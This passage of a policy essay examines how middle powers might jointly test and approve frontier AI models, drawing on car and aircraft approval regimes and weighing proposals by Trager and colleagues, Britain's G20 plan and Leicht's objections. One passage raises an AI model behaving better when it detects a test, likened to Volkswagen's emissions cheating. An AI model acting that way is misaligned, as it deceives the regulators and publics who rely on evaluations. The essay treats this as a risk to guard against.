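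An accident that investigators could trace to one AI model might produce a similar response. But if hackers shut down a hospital, investigators may never learn which model helped them. Regulators also grounded the aircraft only after hundreds of deaths. Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. In October 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS when it approved the aircraft. If countries all relied on one AI test, an error in that test would likewise affect them all.

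### One approval for many countries' roads

Under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicles, a carmaker submits a new model to the authority in one member country, which arranges tests against UN regulations on brakes, headlamps and so on. If the car passes, the authority approves it and checks that the factory keeps building the same product. Every other member that applies those regulations must then accept the approval without repeating the tests, which is called mutual recognition. Britain's medicines regulator, by contrast, can still refuse a drug approved abroad.

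Members update the regulations by a four-fifths majority vote, with the EU voting on behalf of its 27 states. A country can decline to apply a regulation, and then does not have to accept other countries' approvals under it. If a member finds that an approved car does not match the one the authority tested, it can stop sales until the maker corrects the problem.

The agreement also covers products that change after approval. Under a UN regulation in force since 2021, a carmaker must have a system for managing software updates and must check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authority. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for model updates.

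Mutual recognition is only as reliable as the weakest authority taking part. Germany's authority approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests, and other European countries accepted the approvals. American researchers and regulators exposed the deception in 2015. An AI model that behaves better when it seems to detect a test could similarly mislead every country in a recognition scheme.

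The United States does not approve a car's safety before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them later and can order recalls. American officials therefore have no safety approvals to exchange with other countries. But in 2025 the United States used tariffs to get some of the benefits of such an exchange. South Korea agreed to remove its limit of 50,000 cars a year per manufacturer on imports that meet American standards instead of Korean ones, in the same fact sheet that set out a lower American tariff on Korean cars.

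Most large members of the 1958 agreement make cars or parts, so they accept foreign approvals partly because other countries then accept theirs. A mid-sized economy with no frontier developer would not get this benefit from mutual recognition of AI tests. Most of the commercial benefit would go to American developers, who would therefore have a reason to support such a scheme, but its members would have less reason to stay in it.

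### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to enforce common rules. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

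Under the proposal, national regulators would inspect companies. To be certified, a country might have to license the development and release of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and large data centres. That threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. American inspectors, for example, would examine American developers, so no international official would need to see the developers' secrets. The organisation could inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff, which would cost less than building a full agency in every country.

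Aviation already has a form of conditional market access. Trager and colleagues describe how the FAA assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards and can keep airlines out of the United States if their home regulators do not. They also cite a study that found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Countries often fail to punish those that break an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the import ban into their own law in order to be certified. A member that wanted to go easy on an offender would then have to change its law and risk losing its certificate. They admit that this scheme would be harder to start, and that if a key market left, others might follow and the stricter rules could collapse.

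*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin it. Without the United States, however, the members would have to refuse American AI and so give up nearly all the best models at once. On the earlier figures, that would cost an economy of Britain's size $20 billion a year, not counting the loss of foreign goods that contain AI. Since programmers in most countries now use American models to write code, the ban could also cover much ordinary software. The scheme therefore suits a group that already includes the United States and wants to bring in other countries much better than it suits a group of importers.

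### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments already cooperate on how to test models. According to UK AISI (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 and brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

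The network ran three joint tests in its first year. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same questions to one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in method could change the results. The next exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Joint testing suits this subject because an institute in Nairobi can judge answers in Swahili better than one in London.

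The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Members divided up the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is the only network member not among the nine participants UK AISI lists.

These exercises help testers agree on methods, but they do not produce a verdict on a new model before its release, and no member has promised to act on the results. The network could still do much of the technical work that a recognition agreement needs, such as deciding how many attempts testers should make before concluding that a model can't do something. Members may find it harder to agree on how much danger is acceptable. The American institute will keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement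 science, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants political agreement to go with this technical work. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham called for countries to agree on four principles through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

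- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third principle comes closest to a safety test. It does not specify whether experts would examine a model before release, or whether a government could refuse it afterwards, so a country could accept the wording and still keep a purely voluntary system like Britain's.

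AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That offer could matter more to a small government than the principles themselves, because the government could require a test without first hiring dozens of specialists.

Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order risks delay, because every other country can wait for an agreement too, and the G20 decides by consensus, so one reluctant member can hold up the rest. If Britain already had a law, it could offer to recognise other countries' tests in return for recognition of its own.

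The Greek news site Enikos summarises a Politico analysis that compares the plan with Gordon Brown's chairmanship of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. G20 leaders then set up the Financial Stability Board, and members later raised banks' capital requirements through their own laws. So a G20 agreement can lead to binding rules without a treaty. But the American government wanted stricter bank rules in 2009, whereas before the 2026 Miami summit a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The Compact might avoid this objection by using the institutes that countries already have.

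### A plan to pressure the superpowers

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed a far more confrontational strategy, in which middle powers jointly press the United States and China to stop building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Leicht, who opposes the plan, it includes threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks the plan accurately describes what it would take to change American AI development from outside, but that it could not work because it leaves governments no way to back down and greatly rewards any member that defects.

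Unlike a condition of sale, the plan would cover models that a developer uses only internally. But a country that threatens to sabotage an ally risks far more than losing a product, and Britain, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. A safety test requires much less of a group of countries, and its members can abandon it with much less harm to themselves.

### How large a group has to be

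The table extends the earlier estimates of Britain's worth to Anthropic to cover a group of countries. It uses the bottom of the range given for Canada.

| Members of the group | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Yearly profit at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.4–3.2% | $0.5–1.1bn |
| Britain and Japan | 2.9–6.9% | $1.0–2.3bn |
| With South Korea | 4.5–10.6% | $1.5–3.6bn |
| With Canada | 5.4–12.7% | $1.8–4.3bn |
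| With Australia | 6.2–14.6% | $2.1–4.9bn |

All five countries together would provide more revenue than the average for Anthropic's five largest customers. Their share of a developer's worldwide revenue would also exceed 6%, the level at which a year's profit from their markets covers a fine of 3% of that revenue. They could therefore copy the EU's maximum fine with some hope that a developer would pay it and stay, though on the low estimate their share is barely above 6%.

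The group would still find it difficult to impose a test that delayed a model's release worldwide. If it blocked only new models and left older ones on sale, access to its market would be worth 23 to 53 days of worldwide delay a year to Anthropic, compared with 5 to 12 days for Britain alone. Two 30-day tests a year would cause 60 days of delay, and the group would have to provide about 16% of Anthropic's revenue to justify that. Adding Germany and France would bring its share to 19% on the high estimate but only 8% on the low one, and those two would join only with the rest of the EU. A group this size should therefore test models while developers are still preparing them for launch, or accept that its own customers will get them later than customers elsewhere.

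A group can also obtain better protection than one country. If most of the danger came from abroad, Britain's test would prevent only $100 million of harm a year, too little to make its threat to refuse one developer credible if it acted alone. If five countries get the developer to fix the model for all its customers, Britain is also protected against attackers who use the model elsewhere. It then avoids the full $500 million of harm, which makes the threat credible again.

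### What a member gains by leaving

Suppose Anthropic refuses to fix a fault and the five countries block its newest model. Going without the model costs Britain $2 billion a year, or about $170 million a month. Britain can end that loss at any time by leaving the group and letting the model in.

If Britain leaves and the other four hold out and win, it still gets the repaired model without paying for the dispute. If its departure breaks up the group, Britain loses protection worth $500 million a year. But if the dispute would have lasted a year, leaving saves Britain $2 billion, which equals four years of lost protection. By the end of those four years, newer models would probably have replaced the one in dispute. The other four can make the same calculation, so they also have a reason to leave.

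Staying in the group makes sense for a member if the dispute will be short and the group would fail without that member. Three months without the model cost Britain $500 million, the same as a year of protection. A developer that knows this may try to prolong the dispute, or offer one member a data centre or early access to its next model. The American government can offer more, such as a lower tariff, or threaten one member with a higher tariff.

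Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, sees the main strategic appeal of joint action as making each country harder to isolate or coerce. It also says that sharing sovereignty works best when states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. The EU can enforce discipline through shared law, so France cannot simply drop the AI Act during a dispute. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have no common court or parliament, but they could agree to respond together if the United States punished one of them. They could also give a joint panel the power to block models, so that no minister could reverse a decision alone.

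Shared tests save money but do little to keep countries in the group. On the earlier figures, a developer would save $80 million a year. Taxpayers would also save. If a full national institute needed 100 testers at $250,000 each, five institutes would cost $125 million a year. If each country specialised in one or two dangers and needed only 40 testers, the five would cost $50 million. A country that left would therefore lose about $15 million a year in savings, far too little to keep it in the group when going without a model costs it more than that every week. Savings can hold the group together when there is no dispute, but members would need stronger ties to stay together during one.

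### Leicht's case against using middle powers as a lever

Leicht thinks safety campaigners should stop trying to influence American AI development through other countries. He applies this to conditions of sale as well as licences to train. He accepts that the two differ in law, but says a condition of sale regulates development in practice if a company must change how it develops a model to stay in a vital market. He expects the American government to resist such conditions for that reason. He is equally doubtful about the UN, where campaigners have called for red lines on AI, because it has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

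He also argues that these attempts do harm. American politicians can dismiss safety rules as "European-style" imports, and campaigners who say they want to constrain the United States through foreign laws and treaties make any later treaty harder to reach. They also ask their own governments to use scarce influence for the whole world's benefit, which makes officials less willing to listen to them on other subjects, such as defending the country against AI-assisted crime.

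Leicht would put resilience first. He argues that criminals will see rich middle powers as attractive targets, and that governments unable to control the models will have to invest in defences. He suggests linking this work to the rearmament already under way in Europe and East Asia. He also wants these governments to prepare to lose tax revenue and jobs to American companies, because they could not tax and redistribute those companies' profits as Washington can.

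Leicht also proposes that a country secure access to the best models by quickly building data centres and renting them to American developers, who would promise in return to sell there any model they sell in the United States. He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, because a dispute over something else can easily upset such agreements. If Washington tried to cut off an ally, the companies would lobby for an exception to protect their own investments. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 shows the limit of such a contract, because Anthropic had to obey the American directive immediately, whatever it had promised its customers.

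The most ambitious alternative is a frontier model built jointly by the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the United States could withhold both. He suggests that members might have to respond by threatening to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. He thinks the project is the only sure protection against losing access, but doubts it will happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for an investment with no clear prospect of profit.

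### How far the objections apply to a safety test

Leicht's case is strongest against rules that require a developer to slow down or redesign its models, and weaker against a test that is run through an API and delays only local customers. On the example's figures, one shared set of tests and a local delay in all five countries would cost Anthropic $55 million to $100 million a year, compared with at least $2.1 billion of profit in those countries. The EU already demands evidence about models, and most leading developers signed its Code of Practice. The five countries would be vulnerable to American pressure mainly if they used test results to refuse a model.

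His alternatives also depend on testing to some extent. A health service that wants to defend itself against new hacking abilities needs to know what they are, preferably before the model goes on sale. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain's latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Access contracts could also include tests. A country that offered a developer a data centre could ask for early access for its testers in the same negotiation, and the developer would lose something valuable by refusing.

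A joint frontier model would need much more discipline from its members than shared tests would. Each government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars before it saw any result, and the United States could offer any of them chips or a better trade deal to leave. If five countries can't agree to use the same safety report, they are unlikely to build a rival to Anthropic together. Shared tests would be an inexpensive way to learn whether they can cooperate.

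Leicht's point about political attention is harder to answer. By late 2026 presidents and prime ministers were discussing AI in public, which makes quiet technical agreements harder to reach. But public concern also gives governments a reason to regulate, and a safety test meant to protect a country's own people is easier to defend as a national interest than an attempt to slow American research.

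### What the home government's consent would change

American support would reduce most of the obstacles to joint action. Developers could take the test without fear of displeasing their own government, and member countries would have no reason to expect tariffs. Members would also be much less likely to lose every American model at once. They would gain less by leaving the group, because a developer that had to pass the same test at home could hardly refuse it abroad and would have little reason to reward a country that left.

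If the United States agreed, the tests would also cover dangers that importing countries can't address. The American government can send inspectors into a laboratory in California, examine models that the company uses only internally and protect employees who report problems. If Congress created a formal approval, other countries could accept it, as members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals of cars, or use it as a starting point for their own.

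The companies seem more willing than the US government to support shared rules. On 17 June 2026, five days after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). With one set of rules, they would not have to answer to many regulators. But in September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reported that Donald Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

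Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain's plan for the G20 needs China as well as the United States. China's consent matters most for open-weight models, because only the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

The United States would probably expect to set the terms of a joint scheme. If it kept to the scope of its present review, the tests would not cover biological weapons. Importing countries might also get a certificate without much evidence behind it, as they did when the FAA approved the 737 MAX. In return for accepting American approvals, a group of these countries could ask for the full test reports and keep the right to run further tests, as EASA did before it let the 737 MAX fly again.
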